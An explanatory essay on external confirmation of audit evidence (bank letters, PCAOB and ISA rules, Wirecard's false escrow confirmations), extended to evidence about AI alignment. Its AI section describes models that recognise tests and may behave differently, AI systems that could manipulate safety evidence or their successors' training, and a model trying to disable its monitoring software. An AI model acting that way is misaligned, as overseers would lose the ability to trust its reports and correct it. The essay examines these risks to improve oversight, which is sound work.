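# Independent confirmation of evidence: from bank letters in financial audits to AI-generated alignment research

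## What is an external confirmation, and what is the company's own evidence?

An external confirmation is evidence about a specific fact that an auditor obtains directly from an outside party, without the audited company handling the exchange. Auditors mostly use it for items that the outside party has in its own records, such as bank deposits, customer debts and loans. It matters because much of the other evidence in an audit comes from the company being audited. Similarly, the companies that build the most capable AI systems produce much of the evidence about whether those systems are safe, and AI systems now do part of that work. The audit case is older and simpler, and a single bank balance is enough to explain it.

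Suppose a company reports that it had 12 million euros in a bank account on December 31. Its auditor wants to know whether the money was there.

The finance director first shows the auditor an entry for 12 million in the ledger, the company's own record of its transactions. The auditor learns little more than that somebody at the company recorded the figure, because an employee with access to the ledger can type 12 million even if the bank holds nothing.

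The director then takes a bank statement from the files. It carries the bank's name and the same figure, and it is better evidence because lying would now require forging or altering a document. But the company has held the statement since it arrived, if it did come from the bank, and the company chose which papers to show. It may have shown the December statement and withheld the one for January, when the money left again. It may also have withheld a letter pledging the account as security for somebody else's loan.

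Finally, the auditor writes to the bank. The auditor picks the account, checks that the address is the bank's, and sends the request. A bank officer looks up the account in the bank's own system and writes back to the auditor. The answer may well be 12 million for the third time. But for this answer to be false, the bank would have to make a mistake or lie, or someone would have to interfere with the messages between the bank and the auditor. False books at the company would no longer be enough. Both can happen. In June 2020 the auditor of Wirecard, a German payments company, reported that it had received spurious confirmations for about 1.9 billion euros, and refused to sign off the company's 2019 accounts.

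### Who does what in an audit

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States. Under its *AS 1000* (2024), management is responsible for preparing the financial statements and the auditor for giving an opinion on them. The people who rely on that opinion are mostly outsiders who never see the ledger, such as shareholders, bondholders, lenders and other creditors. The auditor owes them "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence that stops short of certainty, and must be independent of the company in fact and in appearance. The auditor also may not assume either that management is honest or that it is dishonest.

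The same arrangement exists outside accounting, so we use general names for two of these roles. The audited entity is the party whose claims are being examined. The verifier is whoever seeks confirmation before relying on those claims, whether an auditor, a technical evaluator or a government official.

The PCAOB's *AS 1105* defines audit evidence broadly, as all the information the auditor uses in reaching an opinion, including information that contradicts management. Internal evidence is the part that the audited entity produces or holds, including its records, test results and statements. By this definition, a bank statement in the company's filing cabinet is internal evidence even though a bank wrote it, because the company has had custody of it.

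A management representation is internal evidence that is easy to mistake for an external confirmation. It is a letter that management signs at the end of an audit, stating, for instance, that it has recorded every transaction and given the auditor all the relevant information. New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB), which publishes a local version of the international audit standards, describes it in *ISA (NZ) 580 Written Representations* (2011) as a written statement by management "to confirm certain matters or to support other audit evidence". Despite the word "confirm", nobody outside the company has confirmed anything. The auditor still needs the letter because, as the XRB explains, an auditor could not conclude that management had handed over everything relevant without asking management whether it had. But the letter is not sufficient evidence on its own for anything it states,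 and even when it is reliable, the auditor has no reason to do less of the other work.

The confirming party is the outsider whom the auditor asks. It must know the fact from its own records or observation. The bank in the example qualifies because it runs the account, but a supplier who has only heard that the company is rich does not. The channel is the route by which the request and the answer travel between the verifier and the confirming party, such as the post, email or an electronic service that passes messages between auditors and banks. Such a service is part of the channel, and the PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), the US rule on confirmations, bars the auditor from using one if the company can override the service's controls against interception and alteration.

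An outsider's reply covers only what the auditor asked. If the auditor asks a bank only about a company's balance, the bank can correctly report 12 million without disclosing what the company owes it. The PCAOB therefore wants auditors to consider also asking the bank about credit lines, other debts and guarantees.

### Outside documents that pass through the company

The bank statement and the bank's reply both come from the bank, and people might casually call either one "confirmation from the bank". In an intermediate case that causes a good deal of trouble, the bank answers the auditor's letter but addresses its reply to the company, and the finance director forwards it to the auditor.

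The bank produced the filed statement in the ordinary course of business, for its customer, before any auditor asked. Auditors routinely use papers of this sort. To check what customers owe, they may look at later cash receipts, shipping documents from carriers, purchase orders and signed contracts, all of which the PCAOB treats as external information that the auditor has obtained indirectly. Such papers can be genuine, but the auditor sees only the ones the company kept and handed over, in the state in which the company handed them over.

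The reply that the director forwards differs from this in one respect, because the bank wrote it in answer to the auditor's question. It looks like a confirmation and may match word for word what the bank would have sent to the auditor, but the company handled it first and could have changed the figure or replaced the letter. Under the US rule, set by the PCAOB, the auditor must ask the bank to send the reply again, directly, and if nothing comes, must treat the case as though the bank had never answered. The international approach is similar. In XRB's *ISA (NZ) 505 External Confirmations* (2011), indirect receipt is one of the two listed signs that a reply may be unreliable. The other is that the reply doesn't seem to come from the party the auditor meant to ask.

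Most documents are now sent as files, and a company can edit a PDF more easily than a letter on headed paper. The PCAOB has added a rule for outside information that a company gives its auditor electronically. The auditor must find out where the information came from and how the company received, kept and processed it, and must then either check the information for changes or test the company's controls over it. The rule applies to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025 (PCAOB, 2025), so for most companies the 2026 accounts are the first it covers. These tests make a forwarded document safer to use, but it still isn't a confirmation, because the auditor received it from the company and not directly from the source.

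Only the direct answer qualifies as an external confirmation, because the auditor chose the question and the respondent, the respondent checked its own records, and the answer did not pass through the company. The answer must also be in writing. If a bank officer tells the auditor by phone that the balance is correct, the XRB does not count the call, and suggests that the auditor ask for the same answer on paper or electronically.

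### Alignment, and the documents that argue for it

An AI model is aligned to the extent that its goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. There is no agreed unit for alignment, and developers tend to measure it by looking for misaligned behaviour. When Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, presented Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported a low level of such behaviour, similar to that of the earlier Opus 4.8. The examples it gave were deceiving people and cooperating with users who want to misuse the model. The finding came from what Anthropic calls an automated alignment assessment.

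One standard form in which developers publish evidence of this kind is the system card, a document released with a model that gives the results of tests on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, covers the model's knowledge of biological and chemical weapons, ability to do AI research, hacking skill, responses to harmful requests and behaviour when it operates a computer by itself. On alignment, the card's summary gives an overall judgement that the risk of catastrophic harm is low and refers to a separate risk report for the reasons.

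A risk report usually covers several models and tries to judge the danger they pose together. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Under the version in force from July 8, 2026, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report covers every publicly released model and some that only the company's own staff use. It sets out the evidence and the safeguards, and explains whether the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The company's own specialists draft it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then approve it and decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for development and release. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted that the company raised its rating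 of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low in February 2026 to low in August.

A safety case is a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Engineers in nuclear power and offshore oil wrote such arguments long before AI developers did. The alignment part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has much the same form. It makes eight numbered claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The third is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report supports this claim with four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes that the company designed to produce bad results, an examination of how it trained these particular models, and its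 alignment assessment of them. This layout lets a critic see which evidence supports which conclusion.

In audit terms, all of these documents come from the preparer. Even if its drafters were candid, a risk report that the chief executive has approved resembles a set of accounts with a management representation attached. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe this as companies "checking their own homework" and think outsiders are right to be sceptical, given how the practice has gone in other industries.

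### When an AI system produces the evidence

AI-generated alignment evidence means experiments, test results, analyses or safety arguments, produced largely by AI systems, about a model's goals and behaviour. It adds a complication that has no real counterpart in accounting. The documents above already include some evidence of this kind.

In the blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) describes how the company produced one set of figures in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity goes through the transcript of each automated test, and a judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. On one scale, a score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of its transcripts,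 compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. The ability to recognise a test, which researchers call "evaluation awareness", affects how far other tests can be trusted, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Yet the measurement of evaluation awareness also depends on a model's scoring. The August risk report also has a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment", in which a Claude model comments on the company's argument that Claude models are safe.

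In its policy, Anthropic considers a stage at which AI systems do much of the research and analysis behind risk assessments and may also be good at deception. For that stage it asks for very high standards of evidence and a careful look at whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. It also thinks that models in heavy use inside AI companies could have the opportunity to interfere with the training of their successors and with the evidence about those successors' safety. An auditor would face a similar problem if the company under audit could get at the audit papers. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 addresses a version of this problem, and one of its main claims is that the model was unable to undermine the alignment assessment.

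So the audited entity may be the developer, the AI system that produced the evidence, or both, and either can be at fault without the other. A developer under commercial pressure might make a result look better than it is. An AI system might produce a false result, either by mistake or because it has learned goals that nobody intended, and the developer might then publish it in good faith. In the second case, the executives who approve the next training run or release are relying on evidence they did not see being prepared, as shareholders do when they read a company's accounts.

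These people might have to rely on a claim that, for example, a model never tried in ten thousand trials to switch off the software that monitors it. The developer's file of results, or an AI system's summary of that file, corresponds to the ledger. In the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic reports that external testing agreed with its own conclusion about the model's ability to do AI research. This corresponds to the forwarded letter because the testers were outsiders, but a reader who has only the card has the developer's account of what they found.

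The third step is harder to match. Anthropic does provide for outside reviewers who receive its risk reports with few redactions and publish their own comments, which need not pass through the company. But these reviewers assess whether a report the company wrote contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, while a bank officer looks up the account itself. Even a full audit may rest on what the company supplies. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

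A bank can confirm a company's balance because it keeps its own record of the account and can send its letter directly to the auditor. Who or what could play the bank's role for a safety result that a developer or its AI system produced?

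## Why do audit rules trust outside evidence more than a company's records?

Auditors wrote to banks and customers to confirm companies' records long before any rule required it. The PCAOB (2023), in the release that introduced its current rule on confirmations, cites a 1912 textbook in which Robert Montgomery noted the importance of confirming bank deposits, customers' debts and loans repayable on demand. But confirmation was optional, and the auditors of McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, skipped it. Their other procedures failed to detect fraudulent inventories and customer debts in the company's accounts. The fraud came to light in 1938.

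The American Institute of Accountants responded within a year. Its first Statement on Auditing Procedure, issued in 1939, required auditors to confirm customer debts directly with the customers in every independent audit, with a few accepted exceptions. From 1942 until the early 1970s, auditors who skipped this step also had to disclose that in their report.

Such a rule is an obvious fit for customer debts, which accountants call receivables. A company can invent an invoice, a delivery and even a customer, and its records will match because the same people made them all. A real customer keeps separate books and knows whether it owes the money.

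The requirement for cash came much later than the one for receivables. The PCAOB's *AS 2310*, which covers fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2025, was the first US standard for listed companies to require auditors to confirm cash held by others or to check it directly in the holder's records. *PCAOB Modernizes Audit Standard for Confirmation*, from Thomson Reuters, reports that most auditors were already confirming cash, and that the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, saw no sense in a rule that covered receivables but not cash.

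### How the standards rank evidence

In *AS 1105*, the PCAOB generalises from receivables to all evidence. It considers evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company more reliable than evidence that comes only from inside the company. It also ranks evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained indirectly, and original documents above photocopies or scans. The company's own information is more reliable when the company has effective controls over it. Controls are arrangements that make errors or fraud harder, such as limiting who can change the ledger or requiring two people to approve each payment.

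The PCAOB qualifies all of this with the words "in general". Evidence from an outsider gets no special weight if the outsider doesn't know the fact or if the company can influence them. If a bank's reply disclaims responsibility for the figures, the auditor must judge how much that weakens the evidence. Good controls can also make a company's own ledger quite strong evidence, so it may be more reliable than a careless letter from outside.

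Audit rules emphasise the source of a document partly because auditors are not good at spotting forgeries. The PCAOB does not expect them to be experts in authenticating documents, although they must do more work when something suggests that a document is false or altered. An auditor who can't recognise a skilled forgery by looking at it has to give more weight to where the document has been than to its appearance.

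The ranking concerns only reliability. Evidence must also be relevant to the claim in question, so an accurate bank letter about the wrong account is useless. The PCAOB's staff guidance *Evaluating Relevance and Reliability of Audit Evidence Obtained From External Sources* notes that the most relevant information may not be the most reliable, and vice versa. An auditor may then need more evidence, from the company or from outside, to make up for the weakness.

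Outside the United States, most auditors work under the International Standards on Auditing or national versions of them. ISA 500, the standard on audit evidence, ranks evidence in much the same way. According to PakAccountants' study guide *ISA 500*, evidence is more reliable when it comes from independent sources outside the company, when the controls over it are effective, when the auditor obtains it directly, and when it is written down, though there are always exceptions.

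The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes these standards, is revising ISA 500. According to the IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), the board unanimously approved a draft in June 2026, published it in early August and is taking comments until December 15. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) lists the last quarter of 2027 as the target for the final text. Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, expects the new rules to apply to periods beginning about 18 months after the board approves them, so the current ISA 500 will probably remain in force for most audits until 2029.

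The draft keeps the idea that the source matters and asks auditors to be more explicit about it. AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) explains that auditors would have to evaluate whether information is relevant and reliable, whereas today they need only consider it. The draft names five attributes of reliability: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. Auditors would judge which of these matter for the purpose at hand. The IAASB would also delete a phrase in a related standard about accepting records and documents as genuine, though auditors would still not have to consider the authenticity of every document.

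In the United States, auditors must now test outside information that a company gives them electronically, or test the company's controls over it. The PCAOB adopted this rule in June 2024. However, under its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), the board will not penalise auditors for skipping a separate test of the information if they have concluded that there is no more than a remote possibility that someone has changed it enough to make it unreliable.

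The PCAOB staff's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information* (2025) illustrates the difference. In one example, the auditor checks operating expenses against PDF invoices from many unrelated vendors. Each invoice is a tiny part of the total, the risk is low, and the company stores the files as they arrive, so no separate test is needed. In another example, the bank sends the company a daily feed of customer payments, which the company converts into a format its accounting system can store. Because the data have passed through the company's software, the auditor has to test them. The auditor can compare some of the payments with bank statements already found reliable, or test the company's controls over the feed.

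In the remaining example, the company provides a list of tax rates, and the auditor looks them up on the tax authorities' websites. This is the easiest solution whenever it is available, because the auditor no longer has to ask whether the company altered its copy.

### What the ranking is worth in numbers

The standards rank evidence by reliability but don't specify how large the differences are. A small calculation with invented figures shows why they can be very large.

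Suppose an auditor starts with a 90% probability that a bank balance exists. Of 1,000 such balances, 900 exist and 100 do not. A balance that exists will almost certainly appear in the ledger. If 99% do, that gives 891 entries. But a company that reports money it doesn't have will usually have put it in the ledger too. If it does so in 80% of cases, there are another 80 entries for money that isn't there. Of the 971 balances in the ledger, 891 are real, so seeing an entry raises the probability that the balance exists from 90% to about 92%.

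The likelihood ratio gives the same result more quickly. It is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To update, one multiplies the starting odds by this ratio:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

For the ledger, the ratio is 99 ÷ 80, or about 1.24, so the odds are 9 × 1.24, or roughly 11 to 1. The table also includes two bank letters that confirm the balance in the same words. One goes directly to the auditor, and the other passes through a dishonest company first.

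| Evidence | Seen if the balance exists | Seen if it does not | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger entry | 99% | 80% | 1.24 | 11.1 to 1 | about 92% |
| Bank's reply, sent directly | 95% | 5% | 19 | 171 to 1 | about 99.4% |
| Bank's reply, passed through a dishonest company | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 10.7 to 1 | about 91% |

The direct reply reduces the auditor's doubt from 10% to about 0.6%. The forwarded reply is slightly weaker evidence than the ledger entry, even though it has the bank's name at the top.

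The ledger entry is weak evidence even though it is the evidence most likely to turn up when the money is there. A real balance produces good-looking evidence of nearly every kind, so the column for real balances hardly varies. The types of evidence differ mainly in the next column, which shows the chance of seeing the same evidence when the money is missing. A dishonest company can produce a ledger entry or a forwarded letter whether or not the balance exists, but it has much less control over a reply that goes directly from the bank to the auditor.

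Letting the company forward the letter is a problem in the minority of cases where somebody has something to hide, and those are the cases the auditor wants to find. Most companies are honest and would forward the letter untouched, so auditors can often rely on forwarded papers without being misled, but in those cases the letter was going to be right anyway.

By the same arithmetic, good controls raise the value of internal records because they make entries harder to fake. If strict controls mean that a false balance gets into the ledger in only 20% of cases instead of 80%, the ratio for a ledger entry rises from 1.24 to almost 5, and the probability rises to about 98%. However, the finance director who runs the controls may be able to bypass them even if a clerk can't.

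It also explains why the PCAOB wants more evidence as the risk of misstatement increases. If the auditor has reason to be suspicious and starts from even odds, the direct reply would raise the probability that the figure is correct to only 95%, and the ledger entry would raise it to about 55%.

According to the PCAOB, auditors cannot make up for poor-quality evidence by collecting more of the same type. For example, if an auditor who has seen a ledger entry asks for a printout of the ledger, the printout will show the same entry whether or not the money exists. Once the auditor has seen the entry, the printout has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the auditor's confidence that the money exists.

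### Knowledge, independence and an untouched channel

The direct reply is strong only because a false balance would so rarely produce it. This low figure of 5% depends on three conditions.

The first is knowledge, which means the bank must look up the account in its own records. Even at an honest bank, an officer might sign whatever arrives without looking. A false balance would then get a signature as often as a true one, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the auditor would be back at 90%. The PCAOB therefore tells auditors to address requests to people or organisations who know about the information, and suggests writing to a particular person inside an organisation when there is a risk of fraud.

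Independence also matters, because a confirming party may know the truth and misreport it. A customer owned by the finance director's brother, for example, may confirm a debt it doesn't owe. The PCAOB requires auditors to consider anything they know about a possible respondent's motives or bias when choosing whom to ask. *AS 1105* has a useful list of things to look for, although the PCAOB wrote it to assess experts hired by the company. Employment, ownership, money, business dealings, contractual rights and family ties can all give a company influence over an expert's judgement. The more influence the company has, the more persuasive the auditor's other evidence must be.

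Finally, the channel has to be untouched, meaning that nobody with an interest in the answer can change it, replace it or write it themselves. In the third row of the table, only this condition fails. The bank knew the balance and was honest about it, but the auditor could not tell the bank's letter from a substitute.

Meeting two of these conditions well can't make up for failing the third. Suppose that, when the money is missing, there is a 2% chance that the bank carelessly confirms the balance anyway, a 2% chance that the bank is in on the fraud, and a 2% chance that someone interferes with the messages. If these risks are unrelated, the chance of a false confirmation is about 6%. If the company carries the letter and the chance of interference rises to 80%, the total rises to 81%. Even a bank that never errs or lies would lower it only to 80%.

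Any outsider a verifier asks about a fact can be ignorant, compromised or impersonated, whether that outsider is a bank or a laboratory asked about an AI developer's test result.

### How the auditor sends a request

The US and international rules on confirmations, *AS 2310* and ISA 505, make most sense as attempts to protect these conditions.

The auditor starts by choosing what to confirm. The PCAOB requires the auditor, not the company, to select the items, send the requests and receive the replies. Even the company's internal auditors may not do these tasks, though they may help elsewhere in the process. If the company could choose the accounts, it could offer only the real ones and would not need to forge anything. When selecting cash items, the auditor considers how the company manages its money and the substance of its dealings with outsiders. For receivables, the auditor also considers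 what makes up the balances.

The auditor must then design the request. A positive request asks the recipient to reply in every case, either by saying whether they agree with a stated figure or by filling in a blank. A blank form can give better evidence, as the PCAOB notes, because the recipient must look up the number and can't just sign. It also takes more work, so fewer people may return it.

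A negative request asks the recipient to reply only if the figure is wrong. This is cheap, but the auditor can't tell whether a silent recipient agreed or threw the letter away. Suppose that 98% of recipients stay silent when the figure is right and 70% stay silent when it is wrong, because most of them never read the letter closely. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 1.4 and raises the auditor's confidence in the figure from 90% to about 93%, hardly more than the ledger does. The PCAOB does not accept negative requests as sufficient on their own. They can help alongside other tests, for instance when an account consists of many small, similar items, when the auditor has good reason to expect few disagreements, or when the risk is low and the company's controls have proved effective.

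Next, the auditor checks the address and sends the request. ISA 505 also puts the auditor in control of the process. The Australian version, published by the AUASB, includes any follow-up request in this. According to the PCAOB, US auditors in practice post or email the request without involving company staff, and give their own office or email address for the reply.

Many confirmations now go through electronic services. The PCAOB found that numerous US banks, and a growing number elsewhere, will answer auditors only through such a service. The auditor has to check that the service's controls are well designed and work, and that the company can't override them, for instance through part-ownership or a contract. Some auditors rely on another auditor's report about the controls. If the auditor tested the controls in the middle of the year, the PCAOB also wants the auditor to consider how long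 ago that was and what has changed since. An auditor who isn't satisfied with the service must contact the bank another way, or look for other evidence if the bank won't answer.

For cash and receivables, the US rule also lets the auditor look directly at information the outside source maintains instead of getting a reply. For example, an auditor might view the company's account on the bank's secure website. This reduces the risk that someone at the bank signs a confirmation carelessly. The PCAOB's instructions on choosing a knowledgeable and unbiased source still apply, and the auditor still has to know that the website really belongs to the bank.

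Auditors of American private companies will soon have a similar duty to confirm cash. In July 2026, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the successor of the body that wrote the 1939 rule, published its Statement on Auditing Standards No. 150. The AICPA (2026) calls a new confirmation requirement the statement's most significant change. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA updates audit standards related to external confirmations*, the statement takes effect for periods ending on or after December 15, 2028, updates the guidance on intermediaries, and sets new conditions for negative confirmation requests. ISA 505 is also under revision. The IAASB discussed a first full draft in September 2026 and was due to review it for publication in December. It plans to consult the public from February 2027 and hopes to finish in early 2028.

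### What the auditor does with the answer, or without one

Even if the reply is "yes", the auditor must consider whether it is reliable. The PCAOB gives some warning signs. The reply may come from an address other than the one the auditor wrote to. It may have no signature or other identification, or include nothing to show that the sender was answering the auditor's request, such as a copy of the request or the earlier emails. An auditor who can't establish that a reply is reliable has to look for other evidence, just as if no reply had come.

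If the reply differs from what the company told the auditor, accountants call it an exception. Suppose the ledger shows that a customer owes 50,000 euros on December 31, but the customer confirms only 40,000. The customer may have sent 10,000 on December 30 that reached the company in January, or the company may have invented the extra 10,000. The auditor must decide whether exceptions, individually or together, indicate a misstatement in the accounts or a weakness in the company's controls. This generally means checking external information, such as the bank's record of the January payment. The auditor should not rely on the company's explanation alone.

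The PCAOB counts it as a nonresponse if the post office returns a confirmation request, if the recipient can't or won't answer, or if the answer is only oral. When a positive request gets no response, the auditor has to follow up with the recipient. If that also fails, the auditor turns to alternative procedures. For a receivable, these can include checking whether the customer paid afterwards and comparing the payment with the invoices, or looking at shipping papers and contracts. For cash, the auditor can look at the account on the bank's website. A later payment is good evidence that somebody owed the money, while a contract from the company's files is much weaker evidence, for the reasons in the table.

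For receivables, but not for cash, the auditor may also rely on external information obtained indirectly if experience with the company or with similar audits shows that neither confirmation nor direct access to outside records is feasible. The auditor must document that decision. If the receivables or the cash carry a significant risk and the auditor has used neither confirmation nor direct access, the auditor must also tell the audit committee, the part of the board that oversees the audit.

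Management can also refuse to let the auditor send the request. The reason may be innocent, such as a legal dispute with the customer that a letter might complicate. Under ISA 505, the auditor must ask for the reason and look for evidence that it is valid, reconsider the risk of misstatement, including fraud, and carry out alternative procedures. If the refusal is unreasonable, or the alternative procedures don't yield reliable evidence, the auditor must raise the matter with those who oversee management and decide how it affects the audit opinion. In the US, the PCAOB's general rule for items that an auditor can't confirm is similar. The auditor may need to perform other procedures and must reconsider the risk of fraud.

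For some items, there is no good alternative to confirmation. ICAEW, a British accountancy body, points out in *External confirmations in an ISA audit* that once an auditor has decided a confirmation is necessary for sufficient evidence, ISA 505 requires the auditor to determine the implications of not getting it. ICAEW also warns that others may challenge auditors who used weaker evidence for something they could have confirmed directly. Refusing therefore has a downside for management, which gives honest managers a reason to let the letter go out and makes a refusal informative.

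### How well does it work?

The 95% and 5% in the table are not measurements. Replacing them with measurements would require data on how often recipients confirm a correct figure and how often they confirm a wrong one. In an ordinary audit, the auditor can get some idea of the response rate by counting replies, but learns very little about how often people approve a wrong figure, because the auditor doesn't know which figures are wrong. A researcher could find out by putting deliberate errors into some requests and counting how many recipients object. The standards contain neither rate, so their ranking is best read as a judgement about which evidence is harder to fake, not as a basis for assigning confirmations a fixed accuracy.

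The rules suggest that customers are less likely than banks to reply, since only receivables have an exemption for poor response. Some requests also look like fraud to their recipients. As the PCAOB describes, auditors of banks used to write routinely to the banks' depositors. Customers have since become wary of phishing, in which criminals send messages to obtain personal or financial information. Many financial institutions and other companies now advise customers not to answer unexpected letters about their accounts, which is sensible but also discourages replies to genuine letters from auditors.

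A low response rate does not by itself make the replies weaker evidence. If half of all recipients throw every letter away, the 95% in the table becomes 47.5% and the 5% becomes 2.5%, so the ratio is still 19. However, the auditor can no longer treat silence as a warning that a customer may not exist, as they could if nearly every real customer answered.

Careless replies are more harmful. Suppose 30% of recipients confirm a false balance because the form already shows the figure and they sign without checking. The ratio falls from 19 to about 3, and the auditor's confidence is 97% instead of the 99.4% in the table. That is more than five times as much doubt, even though every letter went to the right address and came directly back to the auditor. A form that leaves the balance blank may therefore be better, even if it gets fewer replies, than a filled-in form that everyone returns.

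Regulators report more about mistakes by auditors than about mistakes by the people who receive confirmation requests. PCAOB inspections found auditors at large and small firms who had not considered checking where electronic replies came from, had done too little when replies were missing, or had used negative requests where the risk was not low. In some audits, company staff had helped send or receive the confirmations, which removes the main reason for asking an outsider.

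Enforcement cases at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, give a similar picture. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2023) reproduces the PCAOB's argument for the new standard, which draws on these cases. In several of them there was widespread fraud at the company, and the SEC alleged that proper confirmation procedures might have led to its detection. Some auditors had designed their procedures badly, but more often, as the PCAOB summarises the allegations, they had not dealt adequately with warning signs: exceptions, missing replies or replies that should have raised doubts. Regulators bring cases where something has gone wrong, so we can't tell from them how often confirmations fail overall, or how many frauds were never attempted because a letter would go to the bank.

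Sending many more confirmation requests does not necessarily produce correspondingly better evidence. Some commenters raised this objection when the PCAOB proposed stricter requirements in 2010, and the board did not adopt the proposal. The 2023 version exempts receivables that auditors can't feasibly confirm, and also lets auditors directly access information held by the outside source.

Confirmation also suits some claims much better than others. The PCAOB gives as examples the claims that an asset exists, that a transaction took place, that the accounts include all debts, and that the company has the rights and obligations it reports. Valuation, another standard category of claim in accounts, is not among them. A customer can truthfully confirm that it owes 50,000 euros even if it is about to go bankrupt and will never pay, so the auditor learns that the debt exists but not what it is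 worth.

A reply about a balance may also leave out an arrangement that changes its meaning, such as an unwritten promise that the customer can return the goods. For risky or unusual transactions, the PCAOB therefore wants auditors to consider confirming the terms as well as the amount, including any side agreements they have reason to suspect.

Completeness is on the PCAOB's list, but it is harder to confirm than existence. An auditor can check whether a reported loan is real by asking the lender, but to check whether the company has reported all its loans, the auditor must first work out whom to ask. Auditors have good reason to ask known banks about more than the balance, because those banks can disclose debts that the company left out, but auditors can't write to lenders they don't know about.

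## How did Wirecard get false confirmations past its auditors?

The payments company Wirecard was based near Munich and belonged to the DAX 30, the index of Germany's largest listed companies, when it collapsed in June 2020. Its auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), had approved the group accounts for 2016, 2017 and 2018. From January 2019 the Financial Times published articles questioning Wirecard's accounting, and in October 2019 the company's supervisory board hired another accounting firm, KPMG, to investigate. KPMG's *Report concerning the independent special investigation* (2020), dated April 27, describes in detail what evidence there was for money that Wirecard, at the time, still insisted existed.

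### A business that paid its profits into escrow

An acquirer is a firm that accepts card payments for shops and other merchants. In parts of Asia, Wirecard supposedly left this work to three partner companies, in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, and referred merchants to them. Wirecard called this arrangement "third-party acquiring".

If the merchants paid 100 euros in fees and the partner's commission was 60, Wirecard booked 100 as revenue and 60 as a cost, and the partner owed it 40. But Wirecard had also agreed to cover the partner's losses if cardholders reversed their payments or the card networks imposed penalties, and it had to provide cash as security. Most of the 40 therefore went into an escrow account, where a trustee held it for Wirecard in case the partner had a claim.

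Such an arrangement isn't absurd, but it also explained why a very profitable company received so little of its profit. According to Wirecard's books, the partners paid around 1 billion euros into escrow from 2016 to 2018 and only 85 million euros into accounts at Wirecard's own banking subsidiary. KPMG found the 85 million in the subsidiary's bank statements but never received a bank statement for the escrow payments.

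Wirecard's profits also depended on the money in the escrow accounts. KPMG quotes a Financial Times article about an internal spreadsheet in which the three partners contributed 290 million euros to Wirecard's 2016 earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, 95% of the group total. If the escrow accounts were empty, the three partners probably did little real business for Wirecard either.

Wirecard reported the escrow money as cash. KPMG doubted that this was right even if the money existed, because a company can't freely spend cash that secures somebody else's claims. Readers of the balance sheet would have struggled to tell how much of the cash a trustee held.

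### What EY received for 2016 to 2018

KPMG does not name the trustee or the banks. The trustee was Citadelle Corporate Services, a small firm in Singapore, and the accounts were supposedly at OCBC, one of the country's largest banks. Citadelle issued balance confirmations, letters that gave the total it held for each Wirecard company but did not list payments in or out. EY used these letters in its audits.

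KPMG compared the totals with Wirecard's ledger and found no discrepancies. It also found that Wirecard's bookkeepers had not recorded individual payments into escrow. Instead, they had made a single entry each quarter to bring the ledger up to the balance in the trustee's latest letter. The letter and the ledger would have agreed whatever number the trustee wrote down, so in the terms of the earlier calculation, their agreement had a likelihood ratio of 1.

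OCBC's own records could have shown whether the balances existed. In June 2020 the Financial Times reported that EY had not asked OCBC directly about the balances in its audits for 2016 to 2018, and had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and from Wirecard itself. KPMG asked for the bank's statements or confirmations for those years, which it considered "absolutely necessary", but received none. The explanation was that the trustee had ended the relationship in the last quarter of 2019 and no longer answered Wirecard's questions.

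There was also little reason to take the trustee's word. Wirecard could not show KPMG the trustee's annual accounts, or any evidence that anyone had checked its finances, reliability or conflicts of interest before entrusting it with so much money.

The other evidence for these years was no stronger. It consisted of contracts with the partners, the partners' own statements of what they owed, and minutes of quarterly meetings with screenshots of transaction volumes. The contracts for 2016 and 2017 came without price terms, which Wirecard supplied in separate agreements only on April 22, 2020. Wirecard had also told KPMG that there were no formal minutes for the years before 2018, because staff had checked the figures on screen with the partners. But on April 23, four days before KPMG signed its report, EY handed over minutes for 2016 and 2017. KPMG does not say which account is correct, and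 notes that it did not check the authenticity of anything delivered from April 17 onwards.

### The reporters who asked the customers

The Financial Times had meanwhile tried something closer to an auditor's confirmation by contacting 34 customers. Internal documents it had obtained attributed the payments through one partner to these customers. Fifteen said they had never heard of the partner. Eight had shut down by the time their names appeared beside the monthly figures for 2017.

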